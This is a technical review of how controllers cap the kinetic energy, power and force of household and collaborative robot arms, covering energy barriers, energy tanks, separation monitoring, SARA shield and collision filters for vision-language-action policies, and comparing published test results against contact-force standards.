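1X's *NEO*, the product page for its humanoid home robot, lists a weight of 66 lb (30 kg), low-inertia tendon drives, covered joints and a soft polymer lattice over the body. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) reports that motors in the forearm pull the finger tendons at gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in many other robot hands. According to the company, these low ratios let a blow push the fingers back safely.

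Other published figures show that NEO could still hurt someone. Its hands can reach 8.0 m/s. 1X doesn't give their reflected mass, but if it is 1 kg, a hand at that speed has 32 J of kinetic energy. NEO can also lift 154 lb (70 kg), which takes nearly 690 N. Even if two arms share the load equally, each exerts more than twice the ISO limit for sustained pressing on a hand. The fingertips can press with up to 45 N, three times the force at which half of the Mainz volunteers felt pain in the chewing muscle.

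The page also gives a Head Injury Criterion below 250, but doesn't state the speed or posture used in the test. The largest industrial robot in the crash tests reached about 250 at 3.7 m/s. The criterion doesn't cover the face or a trapped head. Nobody outside the company seems to have published measurements of NEO's impacts.

*Fauna Sprout* (2026) presents a smaller humanoid for developers, 1.07 m tall and 22.7 kg, with soft panels and motors that a person can push back. These figures, too, come from the maker, Fauna Robotics, which relies on low mass to keep the robot's kinetic energy down and on conservative torque limits to keep it from pushing hard. But the 12 N limit on the grippers' fingertip force is set in software, so it holds only while that software works.

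## Capping energy and power in the controller

A controller can hold an arm to a much lower limit than its motors would, and an engineer can change that limit between tasks. The dish-stacking arm's motors may be strong enough to lift a cast-iron pan, but its controller can keep the arm's kinetic energy below half a joule. The drawback is that this limit depends on software, sensors and often a model of the arm.

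A controller can cap energy and power in three main ways. An energy barrier limits the arm's kinetic energy at any moment, an energy tank limits the total energy the motors supply to the arm, and a power limit restricts how quickly they supply it.

### Energy barriers

A control barrier function is a quantity that stays at zero or above as long as the robot is within its limit. For an energy cap E_max, and an arm that we treat as a single mass m moving at speed v, it is the unused part of the cap:

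h = E_max − ½·m·v²

A safety filter keeps h from becoming negative by restricting how fast it can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

The designer chooses the constant γ. The closer the arm gets to its cap, the more slowly h may fall. A motor force F adds kinetic energy at a rate of F·v, so the condition becomes

F·v ≤ γ·(E_max − ½·m·v²)

The right-hand side is the power the motors may add. It is zero at the cap and negative above it, where the motors have to brake.

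Suppose the cap is 0.52 J and the policy commands a forward force of 40 N while the 4 kg arm is moving at 0.4 m/s. The arm has 0.32 J of kinetic energy, which is 0.20 J below the cap. If γ is 10 per second, the motors may add 2 W, which at this speed is a force of 5 N. If γ is 50 per second, they may add 10 W, or 25 N. The filter reduces the 40 N to the permitted value and would pass any force below that value unchanged.

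A real arm has several joints, so many combinations of torques satisfy the limit. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's command by solving a small optimisation problem in every control cycle. If q̇ is the list of joint speeds and u the list of joint torques, and another part of the controller cancels gravity, the problem is

minimise |u − u_policy|², subject to u·q̇ ≤ γ·h

Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, give the exact solution. If the policy's command exceeds the permitted power by P watts, and each motor drives one joint, the filter sends

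u = u_policy − P·q̇/|q̇|²

This subtracts torque from each joint in proportion to its speed, as if the arm were moving through a thick liquid.

The guarantee holds for any policy because the inequality contains only the arm's state and the command. Califano and colleagues also prove that the filter's correction never adds energy, whatever controller comes before it. They suggest using the filter with learned controllers, but their experiments used a conventional one. When the target jumped 40 cm sideways, a Franka arm reached 2.3 J without the filter. With a cap of 1 J, the filter effectively limited the energy at all four values of γ they tried.

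### Where an energy barrier fails

A person pushing the arm can add energy to it, as well as the motors. If the filter doesn't account for the power of the push, P_ext, the arm's kinetic energy can settle above the cap by P_ext/γ. A push of 20 N at 0.5 m/s supplies 10 W, so the excess is 0.2 J if γ is 50 per second and 1 J if γ is 10 per second. When Califano and colleagues pushed their arm by hand with a cap of 0.3 J, its energy exceeded the cap, but by less than without the filter. Giving the filter an estimate of the push brought the energy close to the cap. The energy still exceeded the cap briefly, which they attributed to the poor quality of the estimate.

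A high γ therefore helps against pushes, but it also lets the arm approach the cap quickly, and the torque must then change suddenly. In another test, the arm pulled upwards on a string with 50 N until the experimenters released the string. With γ at 50, the energy briefly exceeded the cap, probably because the motors couldn't follow the commanded torque closely enough. At lower values of γ, the energy stayed well below the cap.

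The barrier also doesn't limit how hard a stationary arm presses on a trapped hand, because F·v is zero for any force when v is zero. In the string test, the arm was pulling with 50 N before the release but had no kinetic energy because it wasn't moving. Limiting the force of a stationary arm requires a separate cap on torque.

The barrier also depends on the mass model. If the 4 kg arm picks up a 2 kg pan that the mass model leaves out, the filter still allows 0.51 m/s. The real energy in the direction of motion is then 0.78 J instead of 0.52 J, and the two-mass model gives about 340 N on a clamped hand instead of 280 N.

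Delay also adds energy. If the motors keep pushing with 100 N for 1 ms after the empty arm reaches 0.51 m/s, they add about 0.05 J. In 10 ms they add about 0.6 J, which more than doubles the arm's energy.

Kinetic energy is easier to limit with a barrier function than contact force because it depends only on the robot's motion and mass, though force is closer to what hurts people. A barrier on force is harder because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a single barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins, or when sticking turns into sliding, since the equations of motion change abruptly.

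### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a virtual account in the controller. The controller deducts every joule that the motors give the arm and credits every joule that they take back when braking. If T is the amount in the tank and Δt the length of a control cycle, a command is acceptable if

F·v·Δt ≤ T − ε

where ε is a small reserve. If the command would cost more, the controller multiplies it by

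α = (T − ε)/(F·v·Δt)

The controller in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* scales the whole command so that the force keeps its direction. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler version. Once the tank is down to its reserve, the controller blocks every command except those that would refill it.

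In free motion, the energy that leaves the tank becomes kinetic energy of the arm, so the sum of the two stays constant. The tank's energy never falls below ε. If the arm starts at rest and the tank starts with E_max + ε, the arm's kinetic energy therefore can't exceed E_max, whatever commands the policy issues. With 0.52 J available, a steady force of 20 N on the 4 kg arm uses it up in a tenth of a second. The arm is then moving at 0.51 m/s, and the controller reduces any further push to zero.

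Unlike the barrier, the tank doesn't need the arm's mass for this calculation. A heavier arm moves more slowly on the same energy. However, the proof assumes that the controller cancels gravity correctly, which does require the mass. If the arm lowers an unmodelled 2 kg pan by 10 cm, gravity can add up to 2 J without drawing on the tank.

A person's push also adds energy that the tank didn't supply, so the framework deducts that energy from the tank as well. If the deduction would break the limit, the framework switches on a virtual damper to absorb the excess. The controller must therefore measure or estimate the push, a requirement that was also the barrier's weak point. The reported tests were all in simulation.

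Useful work also empties the tank, which is a bigger practical problem. Wiping a worktop against 10 N of friction takes 10 J per metre, so a tank holding 0.52 J is empty after about 5 cm. If the designer puts 10 J in the tank, the 4 kg arm can finish the metre, but it can also reach 2.2 m/s in free air. Some designs refill the tank, up to a maximum level, with energy that damping has absorbed. In others, a supervising program adds energy as the task requires. Each refill has to account for the energy the arm already has, or the arm can exceed the cap. A barrier avoids this problem because it limits only the arm's current energy, regardless of how much it has already lost to friction.

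### Power limits

An overfilled tank gives almost no protection. With 50 J in the tank, the 4 kg arm can reach 5 m/s before the controller changes a single command. One remedy is to limit how fast energy can leave the tank:

F·v ≤ P_max

If a command requests more power, the controller multiplies it by P_max/(F·v). *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) uses this ratio of allowed to requested power and can scale the command down further to meet an energy limit. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, combine the two limits in one step. They multiply the policy's command by the smallest of

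1, P_max/p and T/(p·Δt)

where p is the size of the power, ignoring its sign. Their tank therefore loses energy even when the motors brake, which makes it stricter than the account described above.

As with the tank, the calculation uses only the command and the arm's speed, so it applies to any policy. But a power limit mainly slows the buildup of energy. At 2 W, the 4 kg arm needs at least a quarter of a second to go from rest to 0.52 J, and a sensor or a person might react in that time. After ten seconds, the arm could have 20 J and be moving at over 3 m/s, so the designer still needs an energy cap.

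Power limits also give little protection against slow crushing. A limit of 2 W permits a force of 200 N at 1 cm/s, and any force once the arm has stopped.

Even the power limit doesn't always hold on real hardware. Huang and colleagues had a Franka arm slide a plastic cylinder by touch through a maze about a metre long. With the tank active, the measured power was above the limit 2.3% of the time under their main policy and 3.1% under a simpler one. The tank therefore did not guarantee the limit, though they regard the tank as reliable. The limit was probably exceeded because the controller scales the commanded force, while the measured force also includes stick-slip friction. The controller also ran at only 100 cycles per second, so the force could change for 10 ms between corrections.

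Limiting energy and power together can be difficult. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent design that combines an energy tank with barrier functions but can't strictly limit both at once.

### Passivity and safety

Energy tanks come from research on passivity, the property of never generating energy. The energy stored in a passive system can't rise by more than the energy supplied to it from outside:

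stored energy now − stored energy at the start ≤ energy supplied

A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, however stiff or heavy, meaning it won't start to shake more and more violently. For any robot that isn't passive, there is some passive object that can make it unstable. Passivity is therefore useful in a household robot, because its engineer can't know every object it will touch.

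However, a falling hammer is also passive, because the definition restricts the creation of new energy but not how much was there at the start or how quickly it comes out. An arm with 50 J in its tank can swing at 5 m/s and still satisfy the inequality. In their 2022 paper on tanks, Califano and colleagues warn that people often confuse passivity with safety, and that a full tank can release its energy dangerously fast. Zanella and colleagues add that a tank that never runs low is little more than a device for proving passivity. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023), which treats the tank as an energy budget for a learned policy, notes that a very full tank can produce "practically unstable behaviors" while still meeting the formal condition.

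Passivity isn't necessary for safety either. Walking requires a regular supply of energy, so a walking robot's controller can't be purely passive, even if the robot is small and slow. An energy barrier can also cap the energy of an arm whose original controller generates energy.

Many robots use an impedance controller, which moves the hand as if a virtual spring and damper connected it to a target. Some recent systems let a policy set the arm's stiffness, and stiffening the spring while it is stretched adds energy. If the hand is 5 cm from its target and the policy raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m, the spring gains 1 J.

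*PaCo-VLA* (2026) places a passivity filter between a vision-language-action model and such a controller. The filter first clips the requested settings to permitted ranges. It then checks each of the six directions of movement and rotation, raises the damping where the margin is too small, and limits any increase in virtual mass if more damping isn't enough. An energy tank then determines how much of the remaining change the controller can apply, and energy absorbed by the damping refills the tank up to a maximum. This prevents the policy from generating energy by repeatedly changing the arm's stiffness. Whether the arm can hurt someone still depends on the size of the tank and the permitted ranges, which passivity doesn't determine.

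### Softening the arm near its limit

A controller can also make the virtual spring weaker as the arm's energy rises. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, add the energy in the spring to the arm's kinetic energy and call the total L. They then reduce the stiffness mainly through a factor

r = 1/[1 + (L/β)^a]

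where β is an energy somewhat below the limit and a determines how sharply the factor falls. When L is small, r is close to 1 and the robot behaves normally. A further term adds damping when the kinetic energy is high, to resist a person's push.

The kinetic energy barrier does not limit the force a stationary arm can apply, because the arm has no kinetic energy. Counting the energy in the controller's virtual spring partly fixes this. In the string test, the arm pulled with 50 N, which means a virtual spring of 200 N/m stored 6.25 J. Limiting that spring to 0.15 J would allow only about 8 N.

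Saqib and colleagues set an energy limit of 0.15 J for one arm of TALOS, a full-size humanoid, and pushed the arm at the shoulder. With fixed stiffness, the energy reached 0.17 J. With the adaptive controller, it stayed below the limit, but the shoulder moved 0.47 radians instead of 0.185, and the arm took 4.3 seconds to return instead of 1.5.

As a backstop, this method is weaker than a barrier. With the settings used on the real robot, r is still 0.39 when the energy reaches the limit, so this factor alone does not prevent the energy from rising further. Whether the energy does rise depends on the tuning and the push. The researchers acknowledge that a strong enough push can break the limit and that the method needs an accurate model of the robot. Their proof covers stability and assumes a fixed target, whereas a learned policy moves its target all the time.

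### ContactRL: a learned handover behind an energy cap

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested an energy-capped learned policy on people. A small UR3e arm with a two-finger gripper picked objects such as screws and cubes from a person's open palm, where the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. The policy learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. It receives the gripper's position and velocity and the hand's position, then outputs the next small movement.

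A filter limits the kinetic energy to 0.30 J, assuming a moving mass of 0.93 kg. This corresponds to a top speed of √(2 × 0.30/0.93), or 0.80 m/s. Every 4 ms, the filter smooths the commanded velocity and compares it with this speed. If the command is too fast, the filter scales it down without changing its direction.

Twelve people took part in 360 handovers, each repeating every combination of five objects and two hand positions three times. The force on the palm stayed below 10 N in every trial and below 7 N in 95% of them. The researchers had set a comfort limit of 50 N, and they write that the energy cap guarantees the force stays within it.

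The two-mass model doesn't support that guarantee. With the standard's stiffness of 75 N/mm, a clamped hand that absorbs 0.30 J receives a peak force of √(2 × 75,000 × 0.30), or about 210 N. A free 0.6 kg hand absorbs only 39% of the energy, but the peak force is still about 130 N. The table compares the published cap with three other cases.

| Case | Speed | Clamped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|---|
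| Published cap, 0.93 kg | 0.80 m/s | 210 N | 130 N |
| Same speed, but a true reflected mass of 3 kg | 0.80 m/s | 380 N | 160 N |
| Speed that keeps a clamped hand at 50 N, 0.93 kg | 0.19 m/s | 50 N | 31 N |
| Speed that keeps a clamped hand at 10 N, 0.93 kg | 0.04 m/s | 10 N | 6 N |

To guarantee that the force on a clamped hand stays within 50 N, the energy cap would have to be about 0.017 J, roughly one eighteenth of the published value. Mulkana and colleagues argue that the cap limits force implicitly, whatever the hand's properties, but in the two-mass model those properties help determine the peak force.

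If the mass is correct, the cap keeps the first impact below the standard's transient limit of 280 N for a hand, so it could be useful against blunt contact. It is less suitable for sharp contact, because 0.30 J is 15 times the energy that Thumm and colleagues allow for a corner striking a clamped hand.

The 0.93 kg figure is doubtful because the paper attributes it to the arm and gripper together, but the gripper alone weighs about that much. The arm weighs about 11 kg, and part of that contributes to the reflected mass. The second row of the table uses 3 kg as an illustration, and at that mass the force on a clamped hand exceeds even the standard's limit.

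The filter scales the speed that the policy requests, and a position controller then carries out the movement. If a hand blocks the arm, the controller can keep pushing to reach its target. Capping the requested speed doesn't limit how hard it pushes, so the robot's own force limits and protective stops would have to.

The low forces in the trials therefore can't be attributed to the cap alone. A peak of 10 N corresponds to a contact speed of about 0.04 m/s for a clamped hand and 0.06 m/s for a free one, less than a tenth of the speed the cap allows. The gripper had probably slowed before it touched anyone. In simulation, the policy's median peak force was below 10 N even without the filter. The trials with people tested only the filtered policy, so nobody measured how much the filter contributed.

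The volunteers were also told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the gripper. The force sensor took a reading every 4 ms, which is about how long the force in the model takes to peak, so it may have missed part of a short impact.

### Training a policy to be gentle and limiting what it can do

ContactRL's low contact forces came largely from the rewards used in training. With a reward only for reaching the hand, 52% of the simulated runs exceeded 50 N. Adding a reward for low contact force reduced this to 13%. A stronger force reward, together with terms for smooth movement and for smaller steps near the hand, reduced it to 0.2%.

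That is a large improvement, but the 0.2% frequency comes from a simulator that represents the hand as a flat 0.5 kg plate. At 50 handovers a day, it would mean one contact above the limit about every ten days. An engineer also can't tell from it how bad the worst contact could be, or what would happen with a hand in a position that training didn't cover.

Despite its name, constrained reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a trained policy will stay within its limits. The two constrained methods in the ContactRL comparison exceeded 50 N in 0.2% and 2.4% of cases. The limits shape what the policy learns during training, but they don't stop it from issuing a command that breaks them afterward. A barrier or a tank is still active at that point and acts on each command as it arrives.

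The two approaches work well together. Huang and colleagues penalised their policies for exceeding the power limit during training and kept the tank active on the real robot. Their main policy, which adjusts a smooth path, completed 89% of the maze runs, while a simpler policy that chooses each velocity separately completed 60%. The researchers report that the simpler policy moved more erratically, so the tank intervened often and made its movements hesitant. A policy that has learned to move gently loses less performance to the limit because the controller rarely changes the policy's commands.

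The proof behind an energy barrier still applies after developers retrain a policy, but they have to measure the forces the policy exerts again because it may be rougher than the old one.

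## Limits that depend on where the person is

A fixed cap has to be low enough for the worst contact the robot could make. If the dish-stacking arm might trap someone's face against a cupboard, the standard's energy limit of 0.11 J restricts the arm, at 4 kg, to 0.23 m/s, even when the kitchen is empty. A sharp corner in the gripper would lower this to 0.1 m/s. Sensors that locate people let the arm move faster when nobody is within reach, but the protection then depends on the sensors finding everyone.

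### Speed and separation monitoring

Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot must always be able to stop before a person can reach it. A simple version uses a light curtain, which stops the robot as soon as someone crosses it. More flexible versions measure the distance to the nearest person and keep it above a protective separation distance:

S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

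The first term is how far the person can move at speed v_h while the robot reacts (T_r) and brakes (T_s). The next two terms are how far the robot moves at speed v_r before it starts to brake, and its braking distance S_s. C is how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives values for a small arm. The person moves at 0.8 m/s and the robot at 0.3 m/s, the robot reacts in 0.08 s and stops in another 0.15 s, and the three allowances total 12 cm. If the arm brakes evenly, S_p is about 35 cm, and the person's movement accounts for just over half of that. If the person moves at 1.6 m/s, S_p is about 53 cm.

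The same rule can serve as a limit on the robot's speed towards the person, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025). If S is the current distance, a is the robot's deceleration and C now covers all the sensing errors, solving for the speed gives

v_max = √[v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − C)] − a·T_r − v_h

Suppose the person can move at 1.6 m/s, the robot reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 5 m/s², and C is 10 cm. The arm may approach at up to 1.3 m/s when the person is a metre away and 0.5 m/s at half a metre, and it must have stopped by 26 cm.

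Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 put the distance formulas in Annex L, which is binding, unlike Annex M. The revision also ties the method more explicitly to the reliability of the safety functions it relies on.

The method rules out contact, so the robot can't take a plate from someone's hand. It also makes the robot stop often. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute the frequent stops to the assumption that people move at a constant speed, and use measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot during a stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) instead uses records of where workers stand to propose a zone size, which people review in the risk assessment before adopting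 it.

### How SARA shield works

Thumm and colleagues combine separation monitoring with energy limits in SARA shield, a safety filter that lets an arm keep moving near a person as long as any possible contact would be gentle enough. On their robot, it repeats these steps about 167 times a second:

1. It plans the next short piece of movement towards the policy's goal and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path.
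2. It computes all the space that the robot and each part of the person's body could occupy until the arm has stopped.
3. If those spaces don't overlap, no contact is possible and the plan passes.
4. If they do overlap, it works out whether the contact could clamp the person or would leave them free to move.
5. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape.
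6. If every part of the plan passes, the arm carries out the short movement. Otherwise it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

The second step uses reachability analysis, which finds every state a system could reach from a set of starting states under any allowed input. Computers usually can't find that set exactly, so the shield uses a slightly larger one that is certain to contain it. The shield encloses each body part and robot link in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. It enlarges the person's capsules to cover sensor error, sensor delay and anywhere the person could move before the arm stops. If the arm needs 0.2 s to stop, a hand moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 32 cm of where it started.

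In the fourth step, the shield assumes clamping unless it can rule it out. Clamping needs a second surface, such as a table, a wall or another part of the robot. The shield can rule out clamping if the body part can't reach that surface, or if the gap is wider than the body part, using measurements that cover 95% of people. It can also rule out clamping if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because one end of a turning link can move away from a table while the other end moves toward it. If both of a person's hands could be in the gap, the shield adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their energy limits.

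### Why the guarantee holds for any policy

The proof works by induction. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) explains it for an earlier shield that allowed no contact with a moving robot. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It makes its first movement only if the shield has verified both that movement and a stop that begins where the movement ends. During each movement, the shield checks the next movement and the stop that would follow it. If both pass, the arm continues. If either fails, the arm carries out the stop already verified. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop.

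The policy only supplies goals, so the proof doesn't depend on how it chooses them. A bad goal can make the arm brake more often but can't remove the verified stop. The policy can also run more slowly than the shield. In one configuration that Thumm and Althoff describe, the policy chooses a goal five times a second while the shield checks the motion 250 times a second.

The proof assumes that the system measures the person's pose with a known maximum error and delay, that the arm follows its planned path with a known maximum error, and that no part of the person approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. For the earlier shield, the assumed maximum was 2 m/s, although both papers cite the same standard. Someone snatching at a falling glass may well move faster than either speed.

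The shield also needs a map of every surface that could trap someone. A factory usually has one, but a kitchen map may leave out a newly opened drawer. The shield could then treat clamped contact as free contact and, for a sharp corner against a hand, allow 0.375 J instead of 0.02 J.

### Speed gains and measured contacts

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated how far the robot would have moved along its path under each method. The table shows this distance for a blunt tool, as a share of the distance an unrestricted robot would have covered.

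| Method | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Separation monitoring that stops at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

With people working beside a real moving robot, SARA shield achieved 93.7% and last-moment stopping 55.9%.

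Even when the shield treats every contact as clamped, it allows more than twice as much progress as the fixed speed cap, so most of the gain doesn't come from classifying contacts. It is unclear why classification adds another ten points with a blunt tool, since the paper's limits for a blunt tool are the same for free and clamped contact.

The team also tested the contacts by having the robot strike a certified force-measuring device with four tool shapes, under settings for five body parts. No reading exceeded its limit. To test free contact, the robot struck a pendulum of 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with the energy limit set between 0.1 and 0.7 J. The energy of the pendulum's swing never exceeded the limit. The pendulum test is weaker evidence, because a pendulum picks up only part of the robot's energy unless the masses match and the collision is elastic, and the results suggested that collisions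 at higher speeds were not elastic.

In both tests, the team gave the shield the body part's location. The results therefore support the energy control but don't measure how well the system would find a person.

### The same check on policies that plan in chunks

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of shield to policies that output a chunk of actions at a time, including SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The filter turns the chunk into one smooth path and changes only the arm's speed along it.

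The filter was tested on a Franka arm in three tasks. When the arm sorted blocks beside a person, the filter allowed no contact while the arm was moving. When the arm took blocks from a moving hand, the limit on its kinetic energy was 0.014 J if the hand was clamped and 0.265 J if it was free. When the arm fed someone with a fork, the limit was 0.001 J, in case the fork touched an eye. At that energy, a 4 kg arm moves at about 2 cm/s.

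Without the filter, the policies broke the safety condition 56% of the time on average, and at least once in every run. With the filter, they never broke it and completed about the same share of tasks (80%, compared with 79% without it). A violation means the arm was moving too fast for a contact that could have happened, not that it hit anyone. In the feeding runs that the team scored, a printed face with a hole for the mouth stood in for the person.

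In the sorting task, the team also tried a barrier filter that steers the arm away from the person. The arm completed 43% of the runs with this filter, compared with 80% with the filter that only slows it. Steering away took the arm to places that the training recordings didn't cover, and the policy often failed to recover. But an arm that only slows down stays on its path, so it can't get round an obstacle that never moves.

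### Filters that keep vision-language-action models at a distance

Most recent filters for vision-language-action models limit distance rather than contact energy. They use the same kind of barrier condition as an energy cap, but h is the gap between the arm and an obstacle.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a separate vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure it. The filter encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, and keeps the two from touching. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified and measured it correctly.

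They tested the filter on SafeLIBERO, their simulated benchmark of household tasks with everyday objects placed in the way. Collisions still occurred in 31% of runs. They attribute these mainly to choosing the wrong obstacle, locating it poorly or underestimating its size, and occasionally to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard.

A filter that looks for obstacles only at the start of a task also fails if the obstacles move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of Hu and colleagues' design, giving it the obstacle's initial position directly from the simulator. With moving obstacles, the robot collided in an average of 71% of runs, compared with 76% without a filter.

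Their own filter, KNOWS, tracks the objects in the scene at every step and treats all of them as obstacles except the one the robot is supposed to pick up. It identifies that object by reading one of the policy's attention heads, internal components whose weights show which parts of the image the policy is using. Reading the head takes less than a millisecond. KNOWS reduced collisions with moving obstacles to 27%, but it collided with stationary obstacles somewhat more often than the simplified filter did.

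*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper. In simulation with a stationary obstacle, this reduced collisions from 31% to 25%. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

*VLPSA* combines readings from laser scanners and depth cameras into a map of occupied space, so it doesn't need to identify obstacles. From the map it computes a function that is zero on every surface and positive in the free space between them. Its filter keeps this function positive over the whole arm and anything the arm holds. When the filter didn't protect the held object, the share of collision-free runs fell from 91% to 77%. The function also stayed positive throughout a test in which a Franka arm moved a banana into a bowl while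 a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way.

The table gives simulated results for the same base policy, π0.5.

| Filter | Collisions, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 83% → 31% | 58% → 68% |
| KNOWS, by Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% |
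| *VLPSA* | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the obstacles and the definitions of a collision differ. *VLPSA* also reran Hu and colleagues' filter under its own conditions. That filter had three times as many collisions but completed more tasks (68%), and both had about the same share of runs that succeeded without a collision.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraint inside the model as it generates actions. In eight SafeLIBERO scenarios with varied target objects, this method avoided collisions in 84% of runs on average, compared with 75% for Hu and colleagues' filter, but the runs took about 50% more steps. Developers would also have to build the constraint into each new model.

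None of these benchmark results concerns injuries to people. SafeLIBERO's obstacles are objects such as milk cartons, and the usual test for a collision is whether the object has moved more than a millimetre. A distance filter does not limit how hard the arm hits if it makes contact.

### Independence from the policy and from perception

A limit that is independent of the policy can still depend on perception. The proof for SARA shield covers every command a policy could issue, but it assumes that the person's measured position is accurate to within a given error. If the tracking system is off by more than that, the proof no longer applies.

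The filter adds less protection if it can make the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose the policy overlooks a person's hand once in 100 tasks, and the filter uses a separate tracking system that also misses it once in 100. If the errors are unrelated, both fail in about one of every 10,000 tasks. If the filter instead gets its information from the policy, both can fail once in 100.

KNOWS comes close to the second case. The policy's attention determines which object the filter ignores, so a different policy can change the constraint as well as the commands. If the policy mistakes a hand for the cup it should pick up, the filter may stop protecting the hand just as the gripper reaches for it. When no object clearly gets the most attention, the filter treats everything as an obstacle. This helps if the policy is uncertain, but not if its attention is clearly on the wrong object.

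Data from Park and colleagues suggest that the filter's information tends to be worse when the policy is about to fail. They compared 44 successful runs with 36 failures and measured how strongly the attention head focused on the correct object early in each run. A randomly chosen success had stronger focus than a randomly chosen failure about 89% of the time. They present this difference as a useful warning signal.

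Hu and colleagues' filter uses a different model from the policy, which is better than sharing one. But both models get similar camera images of the same scene, so glare or an unusual object could cause errors in both. *VLPSA* relies mainly on laser and depth measurements, so it doesn't have to recognise a person to avoid one. However, it has to clear the target object from its map so that the gripper can reach it, and it uses an image detector to choose the region to clear. A hand inside that region could be cleared from the map too.

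### When the system misses a person

Suppose the policy swings the 4 kg arm at 2 m/s towards a hand resting on the worktop. The arm has 8 J of kinetic energy, and the two-mass model gives a force of about 1,100 N on the clamped hand.

| Protection | What happens if the system misses the hand |
|---|---|
| Fixed energy cap of 0.52 J | The arm never exceeds 0.51 m/s, and the force stays at about 280 N |
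| Separation monitoring | The robot doesn't slow down, because the measured distance is too large |
| SARA shield | The robot doesn't slow down, because the shield finds no possible contact |
| Hu and colleagues' filter | The filter ignores the hand, even in plain view, unless the model has named it as the obstacle |
| KNOWS | The filter ignores the hand if the tracker leaves it out or the policy's attention marks it as the target |
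| *VLPSA* | The filter avoids the hand if any sensor has mapped it, and otherwise lets the arm continue |

If a camera stops sending images, the controller can detect the fault and stop the arm, but it gets no such warning when someone is hidden behind an open fridge door. *VLPSA* acknowledges that even perfect sensors can't protect against an obstacle they have never observed.

Filters also differ in what they do when they have found the person but can't find a safe command. KNOWS stops the gripper. Agarwal's filter records the problem and sends the policy's original command to the arm. In 6 of 624 simulated runs, it also guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had given a plausible but incorrect name.

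An engineer can limit the damage by keeping a fixed energy cap in addition to the variable one. The fixed cap can be higher than the clamped-contact limit, so that the arm can still move faster when the sensors detect nobody nearby. A cap of 2 J, for example, would let the 4 kg arm reach 1 m/s. If the sensors missed the hand on the worktop, the force would be about 550 N, half of what the uncapped arm would exert but still twice the standard's limit.

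## Stopping in time and proving that the limit holds

If the cameras miss the hand on the worktop, the arm can still detect the contact and stop. Stopping ends the pressing but usually comes too late to lower the first force peak. Only a limit already active before contact can lower that peak, so engineers need evidence that the limit holds on the finished machine.

### How a robot detects contact

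The cheapest method uses motor current, which is roughly proportional to the motor's torque. The controller calculates how much torque the movement should need and treats any difference from the measured torque as an outside push. But friction in the gearbox also changes the current. TUM's *Collision Detection* lecture slides explain that without a torque sensor in the joint, the robot detects only the sum of friction and contact torque. If the friction is uncertain by 5 N·m, a contact half a metre from the joint can reach 10 N before the robot can distinguish it from friction.

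A torque sensor between the gearbox and the link avoids most of this problem. The controller can then track the arm's momentum and compare its changes with those that gravity, the measured torques and the arm's own motion should cause. Any unexplained change points to a contact torque τ_c. The controller's estimate r follows τ_c with a delay:

dr/dt = K·(τ_c − r)

After a sudden contact, r reaches 63% of the true value in 1/K, or 10 ms if K is 100 per second. An infinitely large K would in theory remove this delay. However, DFKI's *Sensor less Collision Detection and Isolation* notes that sensor noise limits how high engineers can set K.

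A sensitive skin detects contact more directly, but only where it covers the robot. Svarny and colleagues found that triggering a stop by pressing on the air-filled AIRSKIN pads took about 2 N at the point of impact and up to 8 N nearby.

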